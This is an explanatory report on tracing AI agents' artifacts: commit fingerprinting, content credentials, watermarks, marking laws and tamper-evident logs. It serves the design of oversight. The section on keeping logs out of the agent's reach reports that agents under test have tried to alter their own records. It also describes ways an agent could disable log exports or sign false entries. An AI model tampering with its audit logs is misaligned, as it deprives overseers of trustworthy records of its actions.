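When a commit or pull request has no mark, its style may still reveal which agent wrote it. Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, tested this on 33,580 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. He measured 41 features of each, such as the length of the commit messages, the number of bullet points in the description and the density of comments in the code. He trained a classifier on four fifths of the pull requests and tested it on the remaining fifth, then repeated this with a different fifth each time until every pull request had been classified.

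The program reached an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision and recall and is high only if both are high. The 97.2% is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and Codex wrote 65% of them, so it mostly reflects the result for Codex. Giving each agent equal weight lowers the average to about 89%. Claude Code had only 458 pull requests. The program recognised 57% of them and misattributed 137 to Devin.

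The most informative feature was the share of commit messages with more than one line. A trailer adds a line to the message, so the program may have learned an agent's signature rather than its habits. A follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), removed trailers, links, templates and the agents' names before measuring anything. This lowered the weighted F1 by only 0.026, to 0.96. Nearly all the useful information came from commit messages and pull request descriptions, and the code added little.

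Every pull request in the January study's data came from one of five known agents, so the study didn't test whether the program could detect an agent's involvement. That is harder because each agent has its own templates and default style, while people write in many styles, and some of the work under their names is an agent's. Ghaleb found that at least 5% of the 6,618 pull requests that AIDev labels as human disclose an agent in their text.

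The follow-up did add a human class. On a balanced sample, F1 for separating agents from people was 0.89 with all the data and 0.85 with only the text of the pull request. The method could also add a new agent from ten labelled examples. These are good results, but most repositories don't have a balanced mix of agents and people.

### Detecting single commits without signatures

Horikawa and colleagues tested detection under more realistic conditions. They collected 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 established repositories, covering periods before AI assistants, after their arrival, and from June 2025 to August 2026, when coding agents were available. They used bot accounts and trailers to label the commits of five agents (Claude Code, Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules). Then they removed these marks and tested whether detectors could find the commits in repositories that were not in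 the training data.

The main test used two detectors on 2,704,768 commits, 5.9% of them from agents. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, used 32 measured features. TF-IDF weighs words by how distinctive they are. AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random agent commit above a random human one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Detector and input | AUC | Precision | Recall |
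|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF, message and code change | 0.859 | 33.2% | 49.7% |
| TF-IDF, message only | 0.859 | 32.0% | 53.4% |
| TF-IDF, code change only | 0.716 | 14.6% | 38.8% |
| XGBoost, 32 features | 0.792 | 18.4% | 47.3% |

Even the most precise detector was wrong about two thirds of the commits it flagged, and it missed half of the agents' commits. A simpler baseline that used only the counts of message words, changed lines and changed files reached an AUC of 0.789, almost the same as XGBoost. A stronger general-purpose model, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, didn't solve the problem. On a smaller sample of 4,000 commits, it scored 0.802 with 16 examples to learn from, against 0.783 for XGBoost, a difference within the margin of error.

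The detectors rely mostly on message length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words and the median human one had 10. Among commits of similar size from the same repository, language and month, XGBoost's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to guessing. Anyone who tells the agent to write short messages would remove much of the evidence, even without trying to hide anything. People's own messages have also grown longer since AI assistants appeared, which narrows the difference.

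Commits from agents missing from the training data were harder to detect. When Claude Code was left out of training, XGBoost's AUC for it was 0.702 and TF-IDF's was 0.524. At the threshold chosen on the other agents, XGBoost detected 0.5% of Claude Code's commits. An operator that adopts a new agent can't assume that an existing detector will detect its commits.

Performance also changed over time. The same detector, trained on June 2025 data, had an AUC for Copilot of 0.83 in July 2025, 0.61 in May 2026 and 0.78 in August 2026. The temporary drop may have occurred because fewer Copilot commits contained the template line "Initial plan" during that period. An operator using this detector to count Copilot's commits each month could have seen the count fall while Copilot's activity stayed the same.

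### What false alarms mean when agents are rare

Horikawa and colleagues don't give a false-positive rate, the share of human commits that a detector wrongly flags, but their other figures imply one. If π is the agents' share of commits, r is recall, P is precision and f is the false-positive rate, then

f = π r (1 − P) / ((1 − π) P)

The most precise detector has a false-positive rate of (0.059 × 0.497 × 0.668) / (0.941 × 0.332), or about 6.3%. This rate applies to every human commit, and most repositories have many more human commits than agent commits, so even a low rate can produce many false positives. The following table applies the same recall and false-positive rate to a repository with 10,000 commits.

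| Agents' commits | Agents' commits flagged | Human commits flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 5 | 626 | 0.8% |
| 100 (1%) | 50 | 621 | 7% |
| 590 (5.9%) | 293 | 590 | 33% |
| 2,000 (20%) | 994 | 502 | 66% |

In a repository with 100 agent commits, a reviewer would have to examine 671 flagged commits to find 50 of them, and the other 50 would not be flagged. For 90% of the flags in that repository to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.06%, less than a hundredth of its current level.

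Some of the apparent false alarms may be correct, because the study counts any commit without a recognised mark as human. If 5% of those commits really came from agents and the detector flagged half of that 5%, the false-positive rate for people's commits would be about 4%. In the repository with 1% agent commits, 11% of the flags would then be correct, which is better but still far too low for an inventory.

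A detector can still help an operator decide what to examine first. Among the 1% of commits that XGBoost scored highest, 31.6% came from agents, more than five times the overall share. But that top 1% contained only 5.3% of all agent commits, so the operator can't assume that humans wrote the rest.

### Records for individual lines, and signed provenance

A mark on a commit covers every line in it, even if the commit mixes an agent's code with a person's. Several proposals would keep finer records. Gao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making Agent-Mediated Contributions Governable*, describe Agent Trace and related proposals as attempts to record what an agent did, which files or lines it affected, and how others can attribute or audit the work.

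In the load test, a line-level record might attribute lines 40 to 62 of a test file to `run-0412` and the rest to an engineer. Keeping such a record accurate is harder than creating it. If someone inserts ten lines at the top of the file, the agent's lines become 50 to 72. If someone rewrites half of them, the software needs a rule for what still counts as the agent's. The record therefore has to refer to a particular version of the file, and other software has to track the lines through later changes. Horikawa and colleagues recommend that agents save attribution in a form that survives edits and squash merges, such as signed commit metadata, instead of an optional trailer.

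Signing makes it possible to detect later changes to a record. The TODO Group, a network of the offices that manage companies' use of open-source software, discussed an experimental system called OpenFab at a meeting on 30 June. OpenFab works in steps:

1. It turns a request in ordinary language into a specification with criteria that a program can check.
2. It writes or modifies the code and runs the checks.
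3. If they succeed, it produces a signed statement of how it made the code.
4. A set number of people must approve the change, and nobody can merge their own.

The signed statement stays with the repository, so someone can verify it offline or after the project has moved to another hosting site. A session link, by contrast, works only while the company keeps the page online. According to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Codex's links lead to detailed records of prompts and tool calls, but readers must log in to OpenAI to see them.

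OpenFab records which workflow ran, which checks passed and who approved the change. It doesn't try to show that the model would produce the same code again, since the same prompt can give different results. A signature shows who vouched for the record and whether anyone has altered it since, but a false record can still have a valid signature. Code that an agent writes outside the system has no record, so signing makes individual records more trustworthy without making the inventory complete.

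### Disclosure rules in open-source projects

Open-source maintainers can't inspect the logs of strangers who submit code, so they have to ask contributors what tools they used. Horikawa and colleagues describe a case without such disclosure, in which the maintainer of an open-source media player closed a pull request as probably AI-generated. It changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, and its commits had no agent mark. The contributor replied that they had used AI tools only to complete lines. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but nothing in the repository could settle who was right.

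Some projects ban AI-generated contributions, some require disclosure, and others allow the tools but hold a person responsible for the result. Gao and colleagues audited 50 GitHub repositories and found that instructions for agents were common, while rules about AI contributions were uneven and scattered. None had a project-wide arrangement for what contributors must provide and who checks it. The audit covers too few projects to show how common each type of rule is.

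The rule a project chooses affects what evidence remains. A ban gives contributors a reason to remove marks, and the detectors described above are too inaccurate to catch most of those who do. A disclosure rule is easier to follow honestly, though Gao and colleagues cite research showing that developers may emphasise, hide or blur their use of AI depending on what they think a project expects.

Horikawa and colleagues suggest requiring a trailer and checking for it automatically when someone submits code. Such a check works best if every commit must state whether an agent took part. If only agent-assisted commits need a trailer, a missing one could mean that no agent was involved, or that the contributor forgot the trailer or chose not to disclose the agent. Even when every commit must include a statement, the check can't confirm that the statement is true.

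An operator can attribute commits more reliably in its own repositories because it controls the agents' settings. It can require the trailer, prevent agents from changing it, and compare the marked commits with those in the tool log. If a commit in the log has no mark, the marking has failed.

### What a mark proves

A genuine mark is evidence that a particular tool was involved in a commit, but it usually doesn't identify the run. Every Claude Code session can add the same trailer, so if a company's repository gains 400 commits with that trailer in a month, the trailer doesn't show which ones came from the load test. A session link can identify the run if someone with access opens it before the record expires.

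The operator can solve this problem by adding its own trailer, such as `Agent-Run: run-0412`. As with cloud tags, the launcher should supply the value. The pull request should also contain the identifier, in case a squash merge discards the original commit messages. An engineer who later finds the commit (4) can look up the run in the operator's register.

A mark also doesn't show how much of the code the agent wrote. The same VS Code trailer could appear on a commit with a single AI-completed line or on one that an agent wrote entirely. People also change agents' code before and after merging. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes, including bug fixes and edits to fit the project's conventions.

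To measure a person's share of the code, the operator needs a copy of the agent's version from before anyone edited it, which the workspace record from the end of the run can provide. Comparing that copy with the merged commit shows which lines changed in between, although another agent may have made some of those changes.

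## Content credentials and watermarks: what they show once an item is found

Anyone who can edit a commit message can remove or fake the mark in it. Images, recordings and documents can carry a more secure mark called a content credential, a signed record of how software made or changed the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a standards body within the Linux Foundation, maintains the specification. An operator who has found an image can use its credential to learn which tool produced it. But the credential doesn't list the agent's other artifacts, so it helps much more with attribution than with finding artifacts.

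### How a content credential works

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) gives 2.4 as the current version of the specification. When software that supports it creates a file, it takes four steps:

1. It writes assertions, which are statements about the file, such as what happened to it, when, and which software was responsible.
2. It computes a hash of the file and adds it as another assertion. The hash leaves out the part of the file that will hold the credential, because adding the credential would otherwise change the result.
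3. It lists the assertions in a claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It stores everything inside the file, or in a separate "sidecar" file if the format has no room for it.

C2PA calls the resulting package a manifest, and its everyday name is "content credential". If someone later alters the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the manifest, and an altered assertion no longer matches the signed claim. A checking program reports an intact credential as "valid", or as "trusted" if the signer is on C2PA's list. By mid-May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed C2PA's conformance programme. Other products can attach credentials, but checking programs may not recognise their signers.

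A valid signature on a content credential doesn't make its assertions true, as with OpenFab's signed statements about code. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) calls C2PA promising but advises against relying on it yet for high-stakes uses such as journalism or legal evidence. The problem is less serious for an operator than for a newspaper that receives a stranger's photograph, because the operator can compare the credential with its own tool log.

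### An image from generation to upload

The load test left no images, so suppose the company starts another run, `run-0413`, to make a picture for its blog. The agent uses an image service to generate a picture of a server room, uses an editing tool to replace a sign on the wall, and posts the result on a social site.

The image service attaches the first manifest. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) specifies what it must contain for a new AI-generated file. In simplified form, the main assertion could look like this:

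```
{
  "action": "c2pa.created",
  "when": "2026-11-20T14:30:00Z",
  "softwareAgent": { "name": "Example Image Model", "version": "3.5" },
  "digitalSourceType": "trainedAlgorithmicMedia"
}
```

The last line means that a trained model made the whole picture. A reader can verify that the picture hasn't changed since the service signed it and that the service described it as AI-generated. The time in the `when` field is the service's own claim, though a credential can also include a timestamp from an independent authority.

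The editing tool then adds a second manifest. Its first action is `c2pa.opened`, which points to the original as a parent, and its next is `c2pa.edited`, which can include the coordinates of the rectangle that changed. The reader can see both steps and check both signatures, but can compare the picture only with the hash in the newest manifest, because the file no longer contains the original pixels. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) requires the editing tool to validate the earlier manifest and record the result, and the reader has to trust that the tool checked the original correctly.

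Agents often edit images with short scripts, most of which don't write credentials. A script may discard the existing credential or leave it attached to pixels it no longer matches. The reader finds either no credential or a failed check, and neither shows what the script did. If the agent operates an ordinary desktop editor by mouse and keyboard, the record could be misleading. C2PA has a `humanEdits` label for changes that a person makes, and an editor that receives only mouse and keyboard input might apply it to the agent's work.

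Finally, the agent uploads the picture. According to C2PA's deployment guidance, platforms including LinkedIn and YouTube display credentials. Other software may remove the credential when it re-exports the file, and a screenshot never contains it. A reader who finds no credential can't tell whether the picture lost one or never had one, so a missing credential doesn't show that the picture came from a person.

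Even an intact credential may not record where the picture is now, which is the fact an inventory needs most. The editing tool signed the file before the agent uploaded it, so the credential doesn't include the post's address. A site that supports C2PA could add a record of publication, but the operator would have to find the post to read that record.

### Whether a credential can identify the agent, the run or the person

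The `softwareAgent` field identifies the software that performed an action. In the example, this is the image service, and the agent that called it doesn't appear. An optional AI disclosure assertion can add the model's name and a level of human oversight, such as `prompt_guided`, but doesn't identify the human.

C2PA's examples for AI-generated content have no dedicated field for a run, but they allow custom fields, so an operator could add `com.example.runId` to the action. This is a good place for it because version 2.3 treats the later removal of an actions assertion as a validation failure. If the operator doesn't control what an outside image service signs, it can use its own software to add another manifest with the run's identifier as soon as the file arrives.

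Naming a person in a content credential requires an extension. C2PA's *Human and Organizational Identity Recommendation* explains that the core assertions focus on claims made by machines and that other bodies have defined ways to express human identity. The main one is the *Identity Assertion* from the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG), which lets a "named actor" document their connection to a file that they made or that someone else made on their behalf. The Content Authenticity Initiative defines a named actor as a person, device or piece of software, so the assertion could in principle identify the agent as well as the engineer who started it.

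LF Decentralized Trust (2025) describes the result as two responsible parties with two signatures. The tool signs a statement of how it made the file, and the named actor can choose to sign one about their own role. But if the agent can sign with the engineer's credential, that signature doesn't show that the engineer approved this picture.

A credential can also include the inputs to the image model, such as the prompt, reference images and random seed. The prompt could help the operator match a picture to an entry in the tool log. C2PA warns that prompts may contain personal or sensitive information and that tools should get the author's consent before embedding them. When an agent generates the picture, another model usually writes the prompt and may have copied details from a confidential document. A random identifier allows the same match without publishing the prompt. It is also safer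 than a name like `run-0413`, which outsiders could use to estimate how many runs the company has carried out.

### Watermarks and fingerprints

An invisible watermark is a signal in the content itself, such as a pattern of tiny changes to an image's pixels. It can survive a screenshot or re-recording, which would not preserve a content credential. According to C2PA's deployment guidance, a watermark can hold only a small amount of data, and in some cases people can remove it or add it to content where it doesn't belong.

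A 64-bit watermark could distinguish about 18 billion billion images, but it has room for only eight characters of ordinary text, so it makes more sense as a pointer to a record stored elsewhere. A reader extracts the number, looks it up and retrieves the full credential. If the organisation that stores the records deletes them, the number may survive in the image, but it can no longer be used to retrieve the credential.

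A watermark's value for attribution depends on what the generator puts in it. If an image service adds the same signal to every picture, a detector can show only that a picture probably came from that service. If the watermark contains a different number for each picture, and the operator saved that number with the run, the operator can trace the picture to the run.

Fingerprints are another way to recover a lost credential. Software calculates a fingerprint from the content and searches a database for a close match, much as music-recognition apps identify a song from a short clip. The method adds nothing to the file, but a match is only probable. If a fingerprint search wrongly matched one image in 100,000, a search of a million unrelated images would produce about ten false matches, which is more images than many runs create.

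C2PA recommends combining all three methods and calls the result a durable content credential. The combination is more robust, but the operator should still compare the recovered record with the picture itself, because someone could copy the watermark from the company's picture onto another one. The copied watermark would then point to a genuine record of a different image.

### Measuring how many marks survive

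Combining credentials with watermarks can greatly improve recall on a site that strips metadata. In a hypothetical case, a company's agents posted 20 images on one site, and credentials survived on 8. A search for credentials would find 40%. If a watermark detector found watermarks in 9 of the other 12, recall would rise to 85%. Both figures apply only to a site the operator already knows to search.

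Survival depends on what each site does to uploaded files, so the operator needs figures for the sites that its agents use. It can obtain them with a small test:

1. Prepare 100 images with credentials and watermarks, and 100 similar images without either.
2. Upload all of them through the same interface that the agents use.
3. Download them as an ordinary visitor would.
4. Count how many still have a valid credential, how many the site labels as AI-generated, and how many watermarks the detector recognises.

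The counts in step 4 can differ widely; for instance, a site may read the credential and display a label, then remove the credential from the copy that visitors download. The unmarked images show how often the detector or the site's labels are wrong. The operator should also test cropped, compressed and resized copies, because other people may alter an image before reposting it.

If all 20 marked images in a test keep their credentials, the true rate of loss could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level. With 100 images and no losses, the upper limit falls to about 3%. The operator has to repeat the test from time to time because sites change how they process uploads.

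### Turning credentials into an inventory

A credential helps people recognise an agent's work but doesn't show them where it is. An operator who knows that the agent posted somewhere on a website could search that site for images that a certain service signed or that contain a certain run identifier. Images in private accounts or on sites that nobody searches would remain unfound.

C2PA's specification includes manifest repositories, which are databases for recovering credentials that a file has lost. These are also of limited help for an inventory, because the specification describes searching them by hash, watermark or fingerprint, so the operator must already have the image or data from it. Listing everything from `run-0413` would require a register searchable by run.

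The best place to build such a register is the service that signs manifests. If the service signs a file only after saving an entry for it, the register will include every file it signs. Each entry needs only the manifest's unique identifier, the file's hash, any watermark number, the time and the run. An operator that uses an outside image service can build a similar register if its harness reads the manifest identifier from each returned file and saves it with the run.

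The register would still differ from an inventory of what remains. Suppose the agent generates 40 pictures, keeps 3 and posts one of them on four sites. The register would list all 40, although 37 no longer exist, and would have only one entry for the picture with four public copies. It would also omit anything the agent made with a tool that doesn't sign its output. The operator would use the register as a list of candidates, then search for each one by its watermark or fingerprint.

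How much such a register reduces privacy depends on who runs it. A company that lists its own agents' pictures learns little that isn't already in its tool logs. An image service that keeps a register for all its customers would have a list of everything each of them made, including unpublished pictures. Anyone with access to it could look up who created an anonymous political cartoon, even if the cartoon's credential contained no name. The World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* covers external stores of C2PA metadata and the use of C2PA as a new source of data.

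The operator can reduce the privacy risk by leaving out prompts and names, restricting who can search the register, and deleting entries it no longer needs. The public credential then contains only a random number, and only the operator can link that number to a run and a person. An outsider who finds a harmful picture would have to ask the operator to look up the number.

### Which artifacts can carry a mark

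The specification covers most common media formats:

- images, including JPEG, PNG, TIFF and WebP
- video, including MP4 and live streams
- audio, including MP3, WAV and AIFF
- documents, including PDF and common Office formats

According to C2PA's announcement, version 2.3 also added support for plain text documents. Plain text has no separate area for metadata, so an embedded credential has to consist of characters in the text itself, which can be invisible to readers. The credential would be lost if a website removed unusual characters or a person retyped the text. Storing the credential in a separate "sidecar" file avoids this, but an agent that pastes text into a web form has nowhere to attach one.

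Text watermarks, like implicit execution tracing, rely on word choice, and a short passage contains too few choices for a reliable result. A two-sentence comment on an issue tracker would give a detector little evidence, and even a longer text might lose the pattern if someone paraphrased or translated it.

None of the load test's twelve artifacts would normally have a content credential. The comment (11), the paste (12), the scratch script (1), the line in the instruction file (3) and the contents of the commit (4) are plain text, and version control already offers better places to mark the last three. The virtual machine, access key, scheduled job and other cloud resources aren't media. A job has settings and permissions but no media content to watermark, and watermarking an access key would change the key. The same is true of a row that an agent adds to a database. The operator has to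 trace these artifacts through tags and logs.

Credentials are most useful for agents that produce pictures, video, audio or formal documents, especially when those files leave the operator's systems. A marketing agent may leave hundreds of such files on other people's sites, where a tag search can't reach them. For an agent that mainly manages servers, supporting C2PA would add almost nothing to the inventory.

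### Marking laws at the end of 2026

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format as AI-generated or manipulated. An amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), changed the timetable. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a summary by the law firm Cobalt.

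The marking duty applies from 2 August 2026 to systems placed on the market on or after that date. Older systems had until 2 December 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Providers don't have to mark content that was in circulation before 2 August, although the European Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible. The Commission published a voluntary code of practice on marking on 10 June and adopted guidelines on Article 50 on 20 July. According to Cobalt, companies can use the code as a reference point for demonstrating compliance.

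Article 50(4) places a separate duty on deployers, the Act's term for organisations or people using an AI system in their work. They must disclose that a deepfake is artificial. According to Compliance Hub's summary, they must also disclose AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. Ropes & Gray's *You Talkin' to Me?* notes that the Omnibus gave no extension for this duty. An agent that publishes news summaries without human review would probably trigger it, but the load test's comment about a software issue probably wouldn't.

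California's AI Transparency Act applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly users. A 2025 amendment moved its start date to 2 August 2026. The act requires hidden disclosures of the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier in images, video and audio, but not in text. From 1 January 2027, the amendment also requires large online platforms to detect and display provenance data, which may help more credentials survive uploading.

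China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Content took effect in September 2025, together with a national standard, GB 45438-2025. They require visible labels on some content and hidden labels in file metadata, including the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. Otsuka and colleagues warn that an agent meeting the EU's transparency requirements may still violate China's labeling rules.

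The identifiers in the Californian and Chinese rules are the most useful part for an inventory, because a provider could record each one with the customer and run that produced the file. But neither set of rules requires the identifier to indicate the run, so a provider can comply by numbering its files. The operator would then still need its own record of which run received which number.

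## Keeping the records intact and keeping them long enough

An identifier such as `run-0412` on a cloud machine or a commit is useful only if the operator can still look up what that run did. The details are in the logs, but somebody may change or delete entries, or the logs may expire before anyone needs them.

### How a hash chain reveals a changed entry

A tamper-evident log lets people detect later changes to its entries. The simplest kind is a hash chain, in which each entry contains the hash of the one before. If eᵢ is the content of entry i and H is the hash function, then

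hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Three entries from the load test might look like this, with invented four-character hashes (a typical real one has 64 characters):

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create virtual machine | 0000 | 3f9a |
| 2 | Create access key | 3f9a | b210 |
| 3 | Post comment | b210 | 77ce |

Suppose someone changes entry 2 to "List access keys". Its hash becomes, say, 58d1, but entry 3 still contains b210, so a checking program finds the mismatch. Swapping two entries or removing one from the middle also causes a mismatch.

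*halo-record*, an open-source package by Brian Kuan, keeps a hash chain of an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. It combines each record with the previous record's hash, converts the result to a standard form so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and hashes it. Checking the chain requires no secret key, so a customer can do it without trusting the company that ran the agent.

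But anyone who can write to the file can recalculate the hashes. After changing entry 2, they can compute new hashes for entries 2 and 3, and the altered log will pass the check. Deleting entry 3 is even easier, because the other two entries still form a valid chain.

### Why an outsider has to keep the count and the latest hash

A witness is a party outside the operator's control that periodically stores the number of entries in the log and the hash of the latest one. In the example, the witness stores 3 and 77ce. An auditor can later calculate the hash of the third entry and compare it with 77ce, even if the log has since grown to 50 entries. A different hash means that somebody rewrote the log, and a log with fewer than three entries has lost some. Without the count, the auditor would have to search the whole log for 77ce and, if the hash was missing, couldn't tell whether the log had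 been rewritten or had lost entries.

An operator can run its own witness, but this won't convince a customer, because the operator could change both the log and the witness's copy. Kuan hopes to fund his project with a hosted witness service, so he has a commercial interest in the argument for outside witnesses, but the argument follows from how hash chains work.

Log entries are protected only once the witness stores the numbers. If the witness stores them every ten minutes, somebody can still remove up to ten minutes of recent entries without detection. Storing them only at the end of the two-hour load test leaves the whole log exposed until then.

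### Checking one entry without revealing the rest

To check an old entry in a hash chain against the latest hash, an auditor needs every later entry as well. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs, then hashing the pairs, until only one hash remains, called the root. If A, B, C and D are the hashes of four entries, then

```
AB   = H(A, B)
CD   = H(C, D)
root = H(AB, CD)
```

An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. For the third entry, the operator supplies the entry, D and AB. The auditor hashes the entry to get C, combines C with D to get CD, and combines AB with CD to get the root. If this matches the root the witness stored, the entry was in the log at that time. For a log of a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. The operator could use an inclusion proof to show the issue tracker's host the log entry for the comment (11) without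 revealing the rest of the log.

A consistency proof shows that a longer log still begins with the same entries as an earlier version. Suppose the witness stored the root for four entries and the log now has six. The new root combines the old root with EF, the hash of the new pair. The operator sends EF and the new root, and the witness checks that its saved root and EF produce the new root. Other log sizes may require a few more hashes, but the witness doesn't need to read the entries.

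A log's keeper could still show different histories to different people. Those people can detect this by comparing the roots they received, which is one reason to have more than one witness.

### An intact log can still be incomplete

Help Net Security's *Halo-record*, an August 2026 article about Kuan's project, explains that a chain can't prove that the recorder wrote down every action. A valid chain that matches an honest witness shows that the log still matches what the recorder wrote, up to the last time the witness stored its numbers. No hash can show that the recorder missed nothing, because a hash of the recorded actions contains no information about unrecorded ones.

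The *halo-record* documentation states that completeness requires a witness, and the package has a command that gives a "completeness verdict". Completeness here means only that no entry the witness counted has since disappeared. The documentation also notes that an operator could fail to write a record at all. A witness can't detect this because it never counted the missing record.

A perfect chain with an honest witness would protect the tool log's seven entries for the load test from tampering, but recall would still be 58%. A chain also preserves mistakes, so if the harness logged a different command from the one that ran, the wrong text stays in the log with a valid hash.

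The recorder can also miss actions when it fails or falls behind. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification* requires hash-linked records of every governance-relevant event, but also requires that recording never block the critical path. This keeps the system fast, but if the recorder crashes, the agent keeps acting and its actions go unrecorded. For an inventory, it makes sense for the agent to wait for confirmation that an entry has been saved before creating something durable, such as an access key, but not before reading a file. The recorder can also write an entry every minute even when the agent is idle, so that an hour without entries indicates a fault.

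### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

The log must be written and stored where the agent cannot access it. Agents under test have tried to alter their own records, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which the AI evaluation organisation METR produced with a researcher from Redwood Research.

To follow this rule, the operator needs a recorder that runs outside the agent's environment, such as a gateway, and storage in an account that the agent's credentials can't reach. Many storage services also have a write-once setting that prevents deletion until a chosen date. Any key used to sign the log must also stay outside the agent's environment, or the agent could sign false entries.

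The basic way to use *halo-record* is to run the recorder inside the agent's own program, which doesn't satisfy the rule. An agent with a shell under the same user account may be able to edit the file or stop the recorder. The package can also import gateway logs, which is safer if the import runs elsewhere.

A cloud provider writes its control-plane log outside the agent's environment, but an agent with broad permissions might switch off the export of that log or delete stored copies, so the copies belong in a separate account. AWS can also produce and sign hourly digest files, each containing hashes of the log files and a link to the previous digest. The operator can't forge these digests, so AWS acts partly as a witness.

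### What hardware attestation adds

An auditor who trusts the log's hashes still has to trust the software that wrote the entries. Hardware attestation provides evidence about that software. The processor loads the software into a protected area to run, hashes it, and signs the hash with a key built into the chip or derived from one that is. A verifier then compares the signed hash with the hash of the approved software.

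The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would govern TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence), an open specification for such records. The company OPAQUE developed TRACE with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute, then contributed it to the foundation. A TRACE record combines signed evidence about the hardware and software with the agent's policies, the sensitivity of its data and its use of tools.

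If the agent can reach its tools only through a recorder in the protected area, attestation makes a complete record of those tool calls more credible. But it doesn't list what the calls created. The sample record in *TRACE v0.1* describes tool use as follows:

```
"tool_transcript": {
  "hash": "sha256:d4e5f6a7...",
  "call_count": 3
}
```

The hash can show that a stored transcript is unchanged, but the operator has to keep the transcript. If it's lost, the record shows only that there were three calls, which could have created any number of artifacts or none. The agent's identity in the sample ends in `payments-processor/prod`, which appears to name a deployment, so an operator would still need to add a run identifier. The chip can't measure what an outside service did with a request.

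Infosecurity Magazine quotes OPAQUE's chief executive as saying that TRACE lets people prove what agents "actually did". The sample record supports a narrower claim about which software ran and under what policy. Version 0.1 of TRACE was a developer preview that could change in incompatible ways. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in ten weeks, but this isn't a count of users, because automated builds can download a package repeatedly. The announcement originally named the Coalition for Secure AI as host of the technical work, but Infosecurity Magazine later learned that the Linux Foundation and OPAQUE had removed all mentions of the coalition from their statements.

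### The IETF audit architecture

TRACE describes the environment in which an agent ran. The audit architecture by Kühlewind and Birkholz adds evidence from the other participants, because users, agents and services each record their own part of an interaction. In the September version of their draft, an auditing service that is logically distinct from the participants stores the records. If the agent's recorder omitted the comment (11), the issue tracker's record could still reveal it. A single operator's hash chain can't provide such independent evidence.

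The draft uses attestation to establish whether a record is authentic and a transparency log to establish whether it existed as claimed. The log is append-only and issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. Where someone might compromise a log, Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend registering records with several logs and checking that the logs agree.

The paper acknowledges that its architecture can't handle a service that refuses to record what happened, or collusion among operators in every role. The paste site could easily be such a service. The paper's example record of a calendar request names the service and the operation, `create_event`, but has no field for the new event's identifier, which an inventory would need. The examples are illustrative, so a later version could add one.

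The draft has no formal standing in the IETF. *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) requested a meeting to form a working group on the subject, and the IETF declined on 6 July. There are many other proposals for agent records, and *Agent Action Receipts* (2026), itself a draft, discusses seven others. An operator that needs records now will have to choose a format and be prepared to convert the records later.

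### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has three articles on logs, all for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 12* page states that these systems must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and at least six months. Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, notes that other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum.

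These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, they apply from:

- 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III
- 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product laws in Annex I

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* lists employment, education and access to essential services among the Annex III fields. An agent that screens job applications would probably fall within these fields, but one that load-tests a web service probably wouldn't. Most operators therefore have to set their own retention periods for agents like the one in the example.

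None of the three articles explicitly requires a tamper-evident log, but Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, now requires one.

### How long logs last by default

Default retention periods vary widely, even within one cloud provider:

| Record | Usual default |
|---|---|
| Claude Code session files on the user's computer | 30 days |
| GitHub Actions logs and stored files | 90 days |
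| AWS CloudTrail event history | 90 days |
| Azure activity log | 90 days |
| Google Cloud log of administrative activity | 400 days |
| Google Cloud log of data access, where enabled | 30 days |

Vendors can change these defaults, and customers can often export logs to storage that keeps them longer. The operator has to set up the export before the log expires, which in practice means before the run. The operator should also check how long each log is kept. If the cloud log lasts 90 days but the session file lasts only 30, after a month the operator can still see which credential created a resource, but not the command or prompt behind it.

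### Deleting personal data without breaking the log

Longer retention can conflict with privacy law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data no longer than they need it. In some cases people can also demand its deletion, but deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain.

The usual solution is to store the sensitive content separately and put only its hash in the chain. The operator can then delete the content without invalidating the chain. Kühlewind and Birkholz want future record formats to allow this. They warn that public registration reveals when an interaction took place, even if the record contains only a hash.

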